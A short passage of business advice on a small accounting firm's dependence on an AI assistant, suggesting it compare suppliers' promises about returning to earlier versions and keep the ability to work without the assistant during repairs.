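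A small customer has little power to negotiate any of this with a large AI company, but it can compare what suppliers already promise. If none offers a way to return to an earlier version, the accounting firm should make sure it can work without the assistant for as long as a repair might take.
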